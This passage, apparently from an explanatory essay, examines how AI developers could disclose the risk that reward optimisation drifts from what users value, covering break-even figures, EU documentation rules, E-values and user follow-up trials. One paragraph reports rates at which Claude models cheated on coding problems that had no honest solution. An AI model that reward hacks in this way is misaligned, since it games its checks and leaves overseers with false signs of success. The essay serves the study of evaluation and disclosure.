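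They also suspect that researchers publish E-values mainly when the values are large, and expect this to continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis. Such analyses can be very rare without a requirement. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (2025) reviewed about 180 trials that compared treated patients with patients from outside the trial, a design open to confounding. Only two of them estimated how much bias could have affected the result.

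### What developers have to disclose now

The European Union already requires some information about rewards. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and assumptions. For models that pose a systemic risk, providers must also describe their evaluation methods, including how they identify limitations. A break-even figure would fit under either heading, but the annex doesn't require one.

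Developers can complete the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* with little detail about training. It recommends about 400 words for the whole process, including what the model optimises. Its sample answer describes training on human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. A developer could give the same answer for almost any reward, including one that favours flattery. The form has developers report the amount of computation to two significant figures, but not how far the reward rose or how far the policy moved.

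Few people will read these answers. The form reserves them for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive them only on request. Companies that build products on the model have no right to see them. The code recommends publishing documentation but does not require it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Developers also publish their own documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cites changes to grading during reinforcement learning as one reason the model is better aligned than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests for dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the company's investigations of reward hacking.

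Some of these investigations produce numbers. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. The test measures how often a model exploits a gap the testers already know about, whereas a break-even figure would show how large an unknown gap must be to cancel the benefit of training. It is unclear whether any developer has published a break-even figure for a released model.

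In 2022, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that developers of systems that learn from feedback keep Reward Reports, which record what a system optimises and the assumptions behind that choice. Developers would update the reports as they saw how the system behaved in use. These reports would be a natural place for a break-even share, which developers could replace with a measured effect once a follow-up study had results.

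### How a developer could inflate the figure

If customers or regulators started to compare break-even shares, developers would have a reason to raise them, and the easiest way is to choose a starting point that makes the share higher. For example, the ideal KL-penalised policy with a measured gain of 3 has a break-even share of 0.11%. If the developer reaches it in three rounds of training, each with a gain of 1, and measures each round from the end of the previous one, every round has a χ² of 1.72 and a break-even share of 58%. The developer could then publish three figures of 58% for a model whose total change has almost no guarantee.

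A developer can also get a high share by hardly training the assistant. Best-of-2 has a share of 95% because it barely changes the assistant, so the share means little without the measured gain. Estimating χ² from a small sample or assuming that only certain features matter usually raises the share too. In an earlier example, assuming that only a short list of features mattered raised the share for best-of-16 from 43% to 90%.

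Fixed rules would prevent most of this. A regulator or standards body could require developers to measure every release from the same base policy, specify how to estimate χ², and require the figure even when it is unfavourable. An outside auditor would need access to the probabilities that both policies assign to the same answers, which companies rarely provide for their most capable models. These rules would not stop a developer from overestimating how well the reward tracks what users care about, and that estimate matters more than the share.

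### Measuring more outcomes instead

A developer could spend the same effort measuring what the reward leaves out. Suppose the developer randomly gives 400 users the base assistant and another 400 the best-of-16 assistant, then asks both groups a month later how their problems turned out. The 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way. Without the follow-up, the chi-squared bound allows the average to move by up to 2.69 standard deviations. The bound uses the spread among answers to the same prompt, which is smaller than the spread among users. But even if the spread among users were twice the spread among answers, the trial would narrow the range almost tenfold.

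Epidemiologists call a study of many outcomes at once an outcome-wide study. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* sets out a common method for such studies, which includes reporting an E-value for every association. *Positive affect during adolescence and health and well-being in adulthood* gives E-values for dozens of outcomes, from migraines to loneliness. For ten of its 13 measures of physical health, the E-value at the confidence limit is 1.00, which means that the data are consistent with no effect. The results would have looked far more impressive if the paper had reported only the other three measures.

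A developer could publish a similar table showing the measured change in every consideration, including those that didn't move. With 40 considerations, about two would seem to change by chance alone at the usual 5% level, so readers would need to see all of them. Readers could also apply their own weights. For example, someone who cares a lot about dependence on the assistant and little about tone could work out whether the trained policy was better for them.

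Follow-up covers only what somebody thought to ask about, and a trial with 800 users would probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. Some effects also take longer to appear than a model stays in use. If a company replaces its assistant every few months, a year-long study will end after the company has withdrawn the model being studied. A break-even figure for those slow effects can be ready on the day of release.
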